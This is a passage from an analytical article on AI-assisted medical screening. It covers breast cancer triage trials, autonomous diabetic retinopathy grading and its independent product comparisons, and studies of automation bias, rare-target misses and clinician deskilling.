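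They chose each threshold to maximise sensitivity plus specificity, which gives a percentage point of each equal weight. Only 130 of the 22,673 examinations involved a cancer, so one point of specificity is about 225 healthy women and one point of sensitivity is 1.3 cancers. The rule therefore accepts up to 173 extra false flags to find one more cancer. A programme with few radiologists might prefer a different ratio.

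An update to the AI can have similar effects. The later version in *Performance across different versions* gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but the share of interval cancers with the top score did not improve. A hospital that copied MASAI's rule with the new version would send a different set of examinations to double reading.

Kelly and colleagues tested a way of using past images to set the AI software's threshold for each screening service. They chose the threshold that gave the highest sensitivity while keeping recalls and arbitration manageable. They then ran the software at 12 London sites in the winter of 2023–24 without letting it affect anyone's care. After about two weeks, they compared its recall rate with the first human reader's and raised the threshold.

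| | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First two weeks: human recall rate | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| First two weeks: AI recall rate | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| After the change: human recall rate | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| After the change: AI recall rate | 6.7% | 10.0% |

The aim was for the AI's recall rate to be no more than two percentage points above the human rate. Service 1 narrowly met this target, but Service 2 remained more than five points above the human rate. The original thresholds were based on images about eight years old, and since then the services had bought new machines and their readers had become more selective.

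Recall rates are available within days but reveal little about missed cancers. A change like the one in the Philips images would lower the AI's recall rate and could be mistaken for an improvement, just as a faulty laser lowers the recorded defect rate on a railway. Measuring sensitivity takes much longer. The London sites found only 73 cancers in about two months, so an estimate of sensitivity would have a margin of error of about seven points even if the true value were 90%. Until enough cancers have accumulated, a service can test each new version of the AI on a fixed set of images of past cancers. For a new mammography machine, it also needs images of cancers taken on that machine.

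### England's EDITH trial

On 23 November 2026, Cambridge University announced the start of the EDITH trial (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health), which will include nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites. Zhang (2026), in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, reports that Cambridgeshire is the first area to take part and that the National Institute for Health and Care Research is paying £10 million. The trial is late, since pharmaphorum's *NHS trial puts AI for breast cancer screening under scrutiny* had said it would start in April 2025.

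*Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast*, an entry in the ISRCTN trial registry, describes a trial that randomly allocates whole clinic days rather than individual women. This is easier for clinics because everyone who attends on a given day follows the same procedure. The trial includes women unless they opt out.

The EDITH trial has three groups. The University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026) explains that either two experts read a woman's images without AI, or at least one expert reads them using AI. The trial's registry entry lists a cost comparison between two human readers, AI as the second reader and AI for triage, which are presumably the three groups. In all of them, human arbitrators make the final decision. The main outcomes are the cancer detection rate and the recall rate, and researchers will follow the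 women for a further four years to count later cancers.

EDITH will compare several AI programs, according to pharmaphorum, whereas MASAI tested one. It should also measure interval cancers much more precisely. Kelly and colleagues' British data showed about 2.9 interval cancers per 1,000 women. At that rate, each group of 220,000 women would have roughly 640 interval cancers, enough to measure the ratio between two groups to within about 11%, compared with about 30% in MASAI. This estimate ignores the effect of allocating by clinic day.

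Zhang reports that the health service will change its procedure only if AI-supported reading proves as safe and effective as the current one. Results on interval cancers will take years, and by then the programs in the trial will probably be out of date. The registry entry includes a plan to develop methods for monitoring AI after a national rollout, which would help in evaluating newer programs.

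### Costs

The MASAI trial has not yet shown whether AI-supported screening is cost-effective, and its leader, Kristina Lång, says in Medical Dialogues' *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening* that this still needs study. Kelly and colleagues estimated reading time but could not measure the cost of extra clinic visits and tests.

A rough calculation suggests that the saving on reading alone is small. Kelly and colleagues' figures imply 0.8 fewer readings per woman. A reading took about 50 seconds on average in PRAIM, so this would save about 40 seconds per woman, or about £1.30 if a reader's time costs £120 an hour. The software, its installation and its monitoring would have to cost less than that per woman to pay for themselves. Two extra recalls per 1,000 women, as in MASAI's early results, would reduce the saving by 50p per woman if each recall costs £250.

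Britain screens about 2.1 million women a year, so 40 seconds per woman adds up to about 23,000 hours. That is the work of about 14 people reading mammograms full-time, or many more in practice, since radiologists also perform biopsies and see patients. The Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* welcomes EDITH but warns that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists. The economic case for AI may therefore depend less on reading time than on whether earlier detection saves lives and avoids expensive treatment.

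### Overdiagnosis

Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause harm. Finding one is called overdiagnosis, and it can lead to unnecessary surgery and radiotherapy. More sensitive reading may find more of these cancers as well as more of the dangerous ones.

By the end of follow-up in MASAI, doctors had diagnosed about 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group, counting both screening and interval cancers. Random assignment should have given the groups similar numbers of cancers, so apart from chance, the control group probably still had about 65 undiagnosed cancers. Some of these would turn up at the next screening, and others might never have caused harm. Later rounds can help to distinguish the two, because the control group should catch up if AI support only found cancers earlier.

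*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, argues that the extra cancers found in MASAI suggest a real benefit because most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Such cancers are easier to treat, but a slow-growing cancer that would never have caused symptoms can also fit this description. Sánchez points out that none of the trial's three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

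PRAIM gives more reason for concern about unnecessary diagnoses. It found one extra cancer per 1,000 women, and about 60% of these extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts that often never become invasive. Detection of this condition rose by 68%, while detection of invasive cancer rose by 8%, an increase that could be due to chance. The two studies used different AI programs and populations, so the balance between useful and unnecessary diagnoses may vary between products.

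### Countries with one reader

In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so AI could not save work by replacing a second reading, as it did in MASAI. It would be an added expense unless it cleared some women without any human reading.

The gain in detection might carry over to single reading, but MASAI did not test that either. In the trial, two radiologists still read the highest-scoring examinations, those most likely to contain cancer. If an American clinic gave its only reader the same scores and marks, one person would decide on those examinations, using software in much the same role as the CAD of 1998. Current programs are far better at finding cancer, so the result may well be different, but confirming that would require a trial against single reading.

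## Diabetic eye screening: results issued without a human reader

In the breast screening trials, at least one radiologist looked at every woman's images. Scotland's diabetic eye screening programme, however, has used software since 2011 to clear people whose photographs nobody has read, according to Macdonald, Zhelev and colleagues (2025) in *Generating evidence to support the role of AI in diabetic eye screening*. Since 2018, patients have also been able to find out from an American device at their ordinary doctor's office whether they need to see an eye specialist.

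### Photographs and grades

Diabetes can block blood vessels in the retina or make them leak. This damage, diabetic retinopathy, has no early symptoms but can lead to blindness, so screening programmes photograph the retina regularly. The photographs show the optic disc, where the optic nerve enters the eye, and the macula, which is used for fine vision. Scotland's programme takes one photograph of each eye and England's takes two.

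Graders look for particular signs. Gavin (2025), in *Diabetic Eye Screening Grading Scheme Guidance*, sets out the Scottish grades:

| Grade | What the photograph shows | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | No retinopathy | Screening in 12 months, or 24 after two fully clear results |
| R1 | Mild signs, such as one microaneurysm (a tiny bulge in a vessel) | Screening in 12 months |
| R2 | At least four larger haemorrhages in the upper or lower half | Screening in 6 months |
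| R3 | At least four in both halves, or certain vessel changes | Routine referral |
| R4 | Active new vessels, or bleeding into the eye (proliferative retinopathy) | Urgent referral |
| R6 | Too little of the retina to judge | A different examination |

Graders assess the macula separately, because swelling there can damage sight even when the rest of the retina is only mildly affected.

Diabetic eye screening suited early software because the photographs are standardised and the earliest sign is usually a small red dot. Once a program finds one such dot, it can leave the grading to a person. Software could also remove a lot of routine reading. England's graders read over 12 million images a year, according to Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*. In the London programme they studied, 65% of screening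 visits showed no retinopathy.

### Scotland: software clears the healthy eyes

Scotland has three levels of grading. Software usually does the first, junior graders the second and senior graders the third, according to *Design, recruitment, and baseline characteristics of the LENS trial*. The software checks the quality of each image and searches for microaneurysms and dot haemorrhages. If the images are good enough and the software finds neither, the patient returns to routine screening; otherwise, people grade the images.

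Images with any visible retinopathy go to a human grader, a threshold far below the one for referral. This gives the software a safety margin, since an eye with serious disease will usually have some small signs too. Missing a single microaneurysm also does little harm, because R0 and R1 both lead to another screening in 12 months. The margin has shrunk slightly now that two clear results in a row extend the interval to 24 months.

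For an image to count as adequate, the whole optic disc must be visible, the centre of the macula must be at least two disc diameters from the edge of the image, and the fine vessels around that centre must be clear. However, an image that shows referable disease counts as adequate however poor it is. This is sensible because a blurred photograph can show that disease is present but cannot rule it out. If the images are inadequate, staff widen the pupils with eye drops and try again. If that fails, someone examines the eye with a slit lamp, a type of microscope. These examinations supplied 4.2% of the grades in *Rates of referable eye disease*, a study of the Scottish programme.

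Scotland commissioned an audit of the software before adopting it. Fleming, Goatman and colleagues (2010) describe the audit in *Automated grading for diabetic retinopathy*. They ran the software on 78,601 images from 33,535 consecutive patients, all of which people had already graded. The American Academy of Ophthalmology reports that the software performed as well as in an earlier study, and puts the expected reduction in manual grading at more than 45%.

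The screening programme remains responsible for the software's errors. Healthcare Improvement Scotland's national standards, *Diabetic eye screening* (2026), make the programme board accountable for assessment, diagnosis and referral, whether a person or software reads the image.

### The United States: a referral decision in primary care

The American device, originally called IDx-DR and now LumineticsCore, is for adults with diabetes who have no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. A staff member takes two photographs of each eye, and an algorithm checks their focus, colour, exposure and the area they show within seconds. After three failed attempts, staff dilate the pupils and try up to three more times. If the images are still inadequate, the device produces no result and the patient needs an eye examination elsewhere.

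If the images are good enough, separate detectors check for microaneurysms, haemorrhages and fatty deposits. Another algorithm combines their outputs into a result indicating whether the patient has swelling of the macula or more than mild retinopathy.

This threshold is higher than Scotland's because nobody reads the photographs before a referral. A false flag in the United States therefore leads to a specialist visit, rather than extra work for a grader as in Scotland. In the London programme, 20% of visits showed only mild retinopathy and 12% showed disease that needed referral, so referring everyone with any retinopathy would have more than doubled referrals.

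The manufacturer accepts liability by contract, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls exceptional. This protects doctors from being held responsible for a result they did not produce, but it does not help anyone discover a wrong one. A patient whom the device wrongly clears may not find out until a later screening or until their sight deteriorates.

### The 2018 trial

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the device in 2018, based partly on a trial with 900 participants at ten primary care sites, reported in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). The device's maker, IDx, funded the trial, but outside contractors kept the software locked and managed the data. The operators had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training.

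The ground truth was unusually good. Certified photographers took three-dimensional photographs covering more than twice the area the device imaged, and optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show the retina in cross-section. Experts at an independent centre graded the images.

Among the 819 people with complete results, the device detected 173 of the 198 who had more than mild retinopathy or swelling, a sensitivity of 87%. It correctly passed 556 of the other 621, or 90%. It flagged all 16 people with proliferative retinopathy, but missed 3 of the 19 whose OCT scans showed swelling at the centre of the macula.

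Abràmoff and colleagues say that sensitivity exceeded a target of 85%. The trial formally tested whether it exceeded 75%, and the result clearly supports that. The 95% confidence interval runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the trial does not establish that true sensitivity is above 85%.

The device rejected the images of 33 people, 10 of whom had disease. If each rejection leads to a specialist examination, sensitivity becomes 88% and specificity 86%. If those people never have that examination, the device and its follow-up together find only 83% of people with disease.

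No doctors examined the same patients for comparison. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists' examinations had sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% against the same grading standard. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as recommended, so for many the alternative to the device is no examination.

### Seven algorithms on veterans' images

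For *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study* (2021), Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues invited 23 companies to test their software on the same images. Five took part and submitted seven algorithms, one of which had FDA approval. The images came from 23,724 American veterans screened in Seattle and Atlanta between 2006 and 2018. The researchers agreed to label the algorithms A to G instead of naming them.

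Compared with the original human grades, sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86% and specificity from 60% to 84%. The lowest sensitivity may partly reflect unreadable images, which the study counted as cases to refer and which made up 46% of all such cases. An algorithm that detected every case of retinopathy but passed every image that people had called unreadable would have had a sensitivity of 54%. The veterans' programme also refers patients with even mild retinopathy, a stricter threshold than many health systems use.

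A smaller test provides better evidence about missed disease. Specialists regraded 735 screening visits without seeing the original grades, and another specialist settled disagreements. The veterans' original graders had a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 84% against this standard. Algorithms E and F had a higher sensitivity, 93%, but a lower specificity. G was the only algorithm that did not differ significantly from the graders on either measure.

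Algorithm A missed 25.6% of the proliferative cases, which implies 11 of 43, while the human graders missed none. Patients with proliferative retinopathy need urgent treatment, and their cases should have been easy to catch with a threshold set for mild retinopathy.

The algorithms' negative results were more often correct in Atlanta (91% to 98%) than in Seattle (78% to 91%), while their positive results were less often correct. Much of this difference could arise because a smaller share of visits called for referral in Atlanta (15%, counting unreadable images) than in Seattle (30%). An algorithm with 80% sensitivity and 75% specificity at both sites would be correct in 96% of its negative results in Atlanta and 90% in Seattle.

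The sites also differed in image quality. Atlanta dilated everyone's pupils and retook poor photographs, and 2.5% of its visits produced unreadable images. Seattle did not routinely dilate pupils, and 16.2% of its visits produced unreadable images. About half of Atlanta's patients were African American, while 71% of Seattle's were White. Because ethnicity, dilation and staff training differed between the sites, the comparison cannot show whether the algorithms worked differently for different ethnic groups.

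### Eight products in London

The 2025 comparison by Rudnicka and colleagues was much larger and named the products. It covered 201,438 screening visits in north-east London in 2021 and 2022, with about 1.2 million images. Eight of the 25 invited companies took part. The researchers ran the software themselves and compared its results with the programme's final human grades.

| Product | Referable disease flagged | Proliferative disease flagged | False flags when no retinopathy | Visits sent to human graders |
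|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 99.5% | 61.4% | 73.5% |
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 99.4% | 26.4% | 48.5% |
| EyeCheckup | 95.8% | 97.5% | 50.6% | 64.9% |
| OphtAI | 89.8% | 95.8% | 13.2% | 34.1% |
| DRISTi | 87.2% | 98.7% | 38.9% | 49.8% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 97.1% | 8.6% | 28.3% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 96.8% | 4.3% | 22.8% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 97.7% | 18.2% | 32.7% |

Most of the missed referable cases had mild retinopathy with signs of disease at the macula, where human graders also disagree. Misses of proliferative disease were rarer but more dangerous. Of 1,978 visits with proliferative disease, NEC missed about 10 and OphtAI about 83.

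Rudnicka and colleagues conclude that all eight products did at least as well as the first human grader on the more serious grades. For proliferative disease, they compare the products with first graders' referral rate of 95.8%. But first graders noticed at least some retinopathy in 98.4% of these cases, and a second grader reads every image on which the first finds any. The products were also flagging any disease, so 98.4% is the fairer comparison, and only NEC, EyeArt and DRISTi exceeded it. This comparison still favours people somewhat, because a second grader checks only 10% of the images that the first grader calls clear. For the other 90%, the first grader's verdict becomes the standard against which the study judges both people and software.

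For serious disease, each product's sensitivity usually varied by less than two percentage points between ethnic groups. The gaps were larger for referable disease as a whole. DRISTi flagged 91.0% of cases among White patients and 83.9% among Black patients, and Retmarker flagged 87.6% and 80.3%. Among people without referable disease, EyeArt wrongly flagged 36% of White patients and 48% of Black patients, while DRISTi wrongly flagged 54% and 38%. A health service therefore needs results for its own population and for the product it plans to buy.

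MONA's sensitivity for referable disease also varied with age, from 90% in people under 30 to 76% in those aged 75 or over. Older people often have cataracts or small pupils, which make photographs harder for both human readers and software to read.

### Why approved products differ so much

Some of the variation comes from the choice of threshold. NEC flags far more healthy people than MONA but misses far fewer cases. Six of the eight products had a second approved threshold, so a buyer could get different results from the same software.

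Threshold settings cannot explain every difference between the systems. DRISTi and Remidio found almost the same share of referable disease, but DRISTi flagged more than four times as many people with no retinopathy. EyeArt found more disease than EyeCheckup and raised about half as many false flags, so it was better at telling diseased eyes from healthy ones.

Approved products can still differ in these ways, because manufacturers can test them on different images. Macdonald and colleagues point out that a company may choose test images for their cost or convenience, or leave out poor-quality ones. A product trained on a narrow population or a different type of camera can also perform worse on other patients or cameras. Independent comparisons avoid much of this problem by testing every product on the same ordinary images, including poor-quality ones.

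### Refused images and the Thai clinics

Conditions in a working clinic can disrupt autonomous reading, as happened when Google used a learned model in Thailand. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied how nurses at 11 clinics used the model. The nurses had previously sent photographs to specialists and sometimes waited up to ten weeks for an answer, so immediate results could be a large improvement.

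The model rejected 21% of 1,838 images. Many clinics could not darken a room enough for patients' pupils to widen, which made the photographs too dark or blurred. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist, even if the nurse thought the photograph was readable. For some, this meant a long journey and a day off work. Some nurses, fearing unnecessary trips, discouraged patients from taking part.

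The clinics also had to upload the images, which took 60 to 90 seconds on slow internet connections and held up the queue. At one clinic, a two-hour outage cut the number of people screened in a day from 200 to 100. The research team later arranged for specialists to review refused images before deciding whether a patient needed to travel.

The American trial had a similar problem. Only 65% of participants had usable photographs after the first attempt, and almost a quarter needed eye drops. The final refusal rate of 4% depended on staff having time for several attempts, so a busy clinic that skips the retries will have to refer more patients.

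Software can also reject too few images. In London, human graders judged the images from about 5,600 visits unreadable. The published percentages imply that EyeArt cleared about 4% of these visits and MONA more than 60%. Nobody knows how many of these patients had disease, but 30% of the people with rejected images in the American trial did, which suggests that an unreadable image is not a sign of a healthy eye. If software clears such an image, the patient misses the further examination that a human grader would have arranged.

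### Time, attendance and cost

Modern software typically returns a result in under ten seconds, according to Macdonald and colleagues. The greatest benefit of this speed may be that patients can be examined during a visit they are already making. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* reports that autonomous screening raised the completion rate to 100% in ACCESS, a randomised trial in young people with diabetes. In the control group, where patients were referred to an eye specialist, the rate was only 22%.

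Screening helps only if people with disease then get treatment. In the autonomous group of the ACCESS trial, 16 of the 25 participants with abnormal results (64%) went on to see a specialist. This share was much higher than in the control group, perhaps because these participants had just learned that something was wrong. The trial was small and studied young people, so the rate may differ elsewhere.

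Automated screening can cost less when people check the images the software flags. Xie, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) modelled the cost of Singapore's national programme in *Artificial intelligence for teleophthalmology-based diabetic retinopathy screening in a national programme*. Human grading cost $77 per patient per year, full automation $66, and software followed by human grading $62. The human check adds to the cost of reading but saves more by preventing unnecessary specialist visits.

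For the veterans' programme, Lee and colleagues calculated the price at which software would just pay for itself:

value per visit = 10 minutes × reader's pay per minute × share of visits the software clears

This came to $15 to $18 if the software replaced ophthalmologists and $8 to $9 if it replaced optometrists. The ten minutes cover opening the images, reading them and writing a report, so the software would be worth proportionately less if readers worked faster. The calculation excludes the cost of adding the software to the existing system.

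Rudnicka and colleagues cite an estimate, based on older software, that automated grading would save £8 million to £10 million a year in England, or £4 to £5 for each of about two million people. Macdonald and colleagues describe a 2016 evaluation in which two products saved money but gave fewer patients the correct result, mainly because of false positives. *Blindness and visual impairment due to retinal diseases* reports an older Scottish comparison in which manual grading was more accurate but cost about £4,000 for each extra case detected. Whether the extra accuracy justifies that cost depends on how many of those patients would have lost sight before their next screening.

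### Checking the images that software has cleared

Macdonald and colleagues describe an arrangement for England in which software would replace the first grader and people would check 10% of the visits it clears. England already checks 10% of the images that human first graders call clear. A programme could check a larger share at first and reduce it later.

In London, EyeArt cleared about 104,000 visits in two years, including roughly 440 with referable disease and 12 with proliferative disease. A 10% audit sample would contain about 44 of the referable cases. If a software update or new cameras doubled the misses, the sample would contain about 88, and the programme should notice the change well before the two years were over.

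Proliferative disease is too rare for this sampling to work. The sample would contain about one of the 12 missed cases, with a 28% chance of containing none. If such misses tripled to 36, auditors would expect to see only three or four in two years. They would detect the change much faster by using a fixed set of images with known disease, as in breast screening. A programme can also review earlier photographs whenever a patient it previously cleared turns out to have serious disease.

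An audit also cannot find disease that the photographs don't show. In the American trial, expert graders working from photographs identified only 6 of the 19 people whose OCT scans showed swelling at the centre of the macula.

Scotland checks its software in much the same way as its human graders. WHO's *Scotland, United Kingdom* describes continuous internal checks of the software and external checks twice a year. Zachariah, Wykes and Yorston describe an annual check of 500 random images per grader and an external test of 100 images. A random sample of 500 will usually contain very few cases of proliferative disease, so it mainly tests how well a grader handles common, mild signs.

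### Adoption

Scotland's February 2026 standards keep approved grading software in the programme. In England, people still did all the grading when Macdonald and colleagues wrote in 2025. They recommend testing software in the live service, where it might change how people grade, and measuring the accuracy of the whole programme instead of the software alone. In December 2025, the team behind the London comparison hoped to host approved algorithms centrally so that screening centres across the country could submit images, according to The Ophthalmologist's *World-first platform sets new standard for fair and transparent AI evaluation*. England and Wales screen more than three million people every one to two years, so even a small error rate would affect many patients.

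In the United States, the FDA cleared EyeArt in 2020, and the maker of IDx-DR says that more than 1,000 clinics have its device. A newer version of the device, LumineticsGo, uses a cheaper handheld camera and takes one photograph per eye, according to *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*. This should make screening easier to offer, but the camera captures less of the retina, with less contrast, so the original trial's accuracy figures may not apply to the new version.

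Most trials of these devices still come from their makers. For example, *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, August 2026) reported three studies of a rival device in more than 1,200 patients, and most of the team worked for its manufacturer. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia*, a 2026 review, notes that most of the evidence in this field concerns accuracy and that few trials measure what happens to patients. The best independent comparisons, from London and the veterans' programme, tested software on stored images, so they cannot show how many patients in a working clinic would get a usable photograph, attend a referral and keep their sight.

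## Experiments on people who review a machine's findings

Most of the arrangements described so far rely on a person to catch the software's mistakes, and there are signs that people do this badly. Analysts at Braidwood rejected a correct flag in two inspections, and German radiologists found fewer cancers among mammograms that software had tagged as normal. In ordinary work, nobody controls when the software is wrong, so it is hard to tell whether a reviewer trusted it too much, looked too briefly or had an image that nobody could have read correctly. Some researchers have therefore made up the software's answers, and others have shown people similar images with and without the output of real software.

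### Wrong ratings on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested BI-RADS rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. BI-RADS is a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. According to Sánchez, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

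| Radiologists | Correct rating when the suggestion was right | Correct rating when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience reduced the effect, but even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The table compares radiologists' ratings after correct and wrong suggestions but does not show how they would have done alone, so part of the gap may come from correct suggestions helping them. A wrong rating also does not always mean a missed cancer, because some neighbouring categories lead to the same next step.

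Useful software would be wrong much less often than 12 times in 40, so the experiment is a poor guide to how many mistakes would occur in a clinic. But it may not exaggerate how people respond to each mistake, because radiologists who noticed several bad suggestions had a reason to become suspicious, and users of a better product would see fewer bad suggestions.

Reviewers may also search less carefully after a reassuring result. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an experiment in which median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly cleared mammograms that showed cancer. Eye tracking showed that radiologists fixated less often and for less time on these cases.

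Evidence from working practice is harder to interpret. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists across more than 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced a program that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists initially rejected 30% of the clots the program flagged, but only 12% by the second year.

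The radiologists may have learned that the program was good, or they may have stopped checking it. We can't tell which from agreement rates without knowing which flags were correct. If 80% were correct, radiologists who rejected 30 flags in 100 would have dismissed at least 10 real clots, and those who rejected 12 in 100 would have accepted at least 8 incorrect flags.

Patient mortality did not change, although the number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled. This is some evidence against serious harm, but mortality is a crude measure of reading errors because many other things affect whether a patient survives. The reviews also varied widely between radiologists, some of whom rejected half of the program's flags while others accepted nearly all of them.

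### Why accurate advice did not help with chest X-rays

People can also underuse good advice. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested 227 professional radiologists on chest X-rays from 324 patients. The radiologists saw some X-rays with no other information, some with an AI program's estimate of the probability of each condition, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. The cases were past ones, but the radiologists worked remotely through an interface like the one they normally use.

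Few chest conditions have a definitive test, so the ground truth was the averaged opinion of five chest specialists. The program had an AUROC of 0.85 against this standard and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of one radiologist's judgment with the program's would have reached 0.88.

Nevertheless, seeing the program's predictions did not improve the radiologists' average accuracy and made them about 4% slower, even though their own estimates moved 18% closer to the program's. The predictions improved accuracy when the program gave a condition a very low probability, but reduced it when the probability was intermediate. By contrast, seeing the clinical history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%. The program did not have that history, which is one reason to keep people involved.

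To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how a radiologist's opinion changes after seeing the prediction:

new log-odds = d × (radiologist's own log-odds) + b × (evidence from the AI)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds that the patient has the condition. The AI's evidence is the logarithm of a ratio: how likely its prediction is if the patient has the condition, divided by how likely it is if the patient doesn't. An ideal reader would set both b and d to 1 and count only the evidence that the AI adds to what the reader has already seen. The best-fitting model had b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight that an ideal reader would. They also treated its evidence as independent of their own, even though both came largely from the same X-ray.

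Underweighting alone would do no harm, because a radiologist who moves only part of the way towards the right answer still ends up closer to it. But assuming independence can move a radiologist in the wrong direction.

Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and estimates the probability at 50%, while the AI's prediction is 30%. On its own, 30% is evidence for the condition, because it is three times the usual rate. In terms of odds, it is (0.3/0.7)/(0.1/0.9), or about 3.9, times the usual rate. With the weights above, the radiologist's estimate rises from 50% to 59%. However, the AI's prediction already takes the shadow into account and is lower than the radiologist's, so it may well be a reason to lower the estimate.

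In the experiment, the gains and losses cancelled out. The radiologists' error, measured as the gap between a radiologist's estimate and the specialists' verdict on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.22.

| Effect of treating the AI's evidence as independent | Share of readings | Change in error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, without going too far | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Right direction, but possibly too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
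| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 |

Weighted by their shares, these changes add up to about +0.002, which is practically zero.

Radiologists relied too little on the AI in this experiment, while those in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment seemed to rely on it too much. The two results are compatible because a reader who gives good software too little weight overall can still follow it when it is wrong, especially in an ambiguous image. The advice also differed, since Dratsch and colleagues suggested one definite rating after ten correct ones, whereas Agarwal and colleagues showed probabilities, many of which indicated uncertainty. The software in the chest study dates from 2019, so a current program might deserve even more weight.

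### Rare defects are easier to miss

Reviewers also often miss things that seldom appear, a problem unrelated to their trust in machines. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this by having volunteers search for tools in cluttered images resembling luggage X-rays. When the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that false alarms fell at the same time. People had raised the threshold at which they would report a target.

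People also tend to miss a type of target more often when that type is rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-search game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An inspector who regularly finds common defects may still overlook an unusual one.

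Habit may explain part of the laboratory effect, because people who nearly always press the "nothing there" button sometimes press it too soon. Habit is less likely to explain such an effect among radiologists who mark an image and write a report. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested such radiologists during their normal work at a Boston hospital.

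Over nine months, researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the workload of 14 radiologists. This raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where the prevalence was 50%.

| | Normal work, about 1% with cancer | Laboratory, 50% with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy women flagged | 20% | 27% |

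Seven of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed were found by all six radiologists in the laboratory, and each of the other eight was found by at least one, so the signs were visible. A higher threshold in normal work explains some of the misses, but perhaps not all. From the figures, d′, which does not depend on the threshold, works out at about 1.4 in normal work and 1.8 in the laboratory, though 100 cases are too few to be sure of the difference.

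The two settings differed in more than prevalence. The radiologists knew that the laboratory cases would not affect any patient, which Evans and colleagues argue should have made them more careful in the clinic. But the radiologists also had other work to do in the clinic, and the laboratory had none of the usual interruptions.

For someone who checks software, the danger depends on which items they see. In the earlier example of 10,000 items, 1% were defective, but only about one in 930 of the items the software passed was defective. A person who audits the passed items is therefore looking for defects about nine times rarer than before, which makes the task harder. Of the flagged items, 13% were defective, which should keep a reviewer more alert. At a plant like Braidwood, though, even the flagged items are mostly sound.

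Sorting can also change people's thresholds. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that software can leave a radiologist with a reading list with an unusually high share of cancers. The radiologist might then recall women more readily than in ordinary screening. A hospital that introduces triage should therefore measure radiologists' performance separately on the high-risk and low-risk lists, and not assume that their old accuracy applies to either.

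### Colonoscopy without the AI

Using the software regularly might also make people worse at reviewing images without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI marks suspicious growths on the live video.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 for a randomised trial, in which they used AI on some days and not on others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after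 (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The trial randomised which days used AI, but not the before-and-after comparison. Other changes during those months could have affected the result, and there was no comparison group of similar centres that never introduced AI. Patients in the later period were younger, which would lower the detection rate, but a larger share were men, which would raise it. After adjusting for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower in the later period.

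The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, at 0.062 before and 0.063 after. The missed growths may therefore have been mostly less advanced, although the study was too small to rule out a change in how many advanced ones were found. Three months is a short time to lose a skill after an average of 27.6 years in the profession. Doctors may instead have become less attentive on days when nothing on the screen prompted them. In an article carried by The Hospitalist, Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the decline "points to a genuine change in behavior", which could reflect either reduced attention or a lasting loss of skill.

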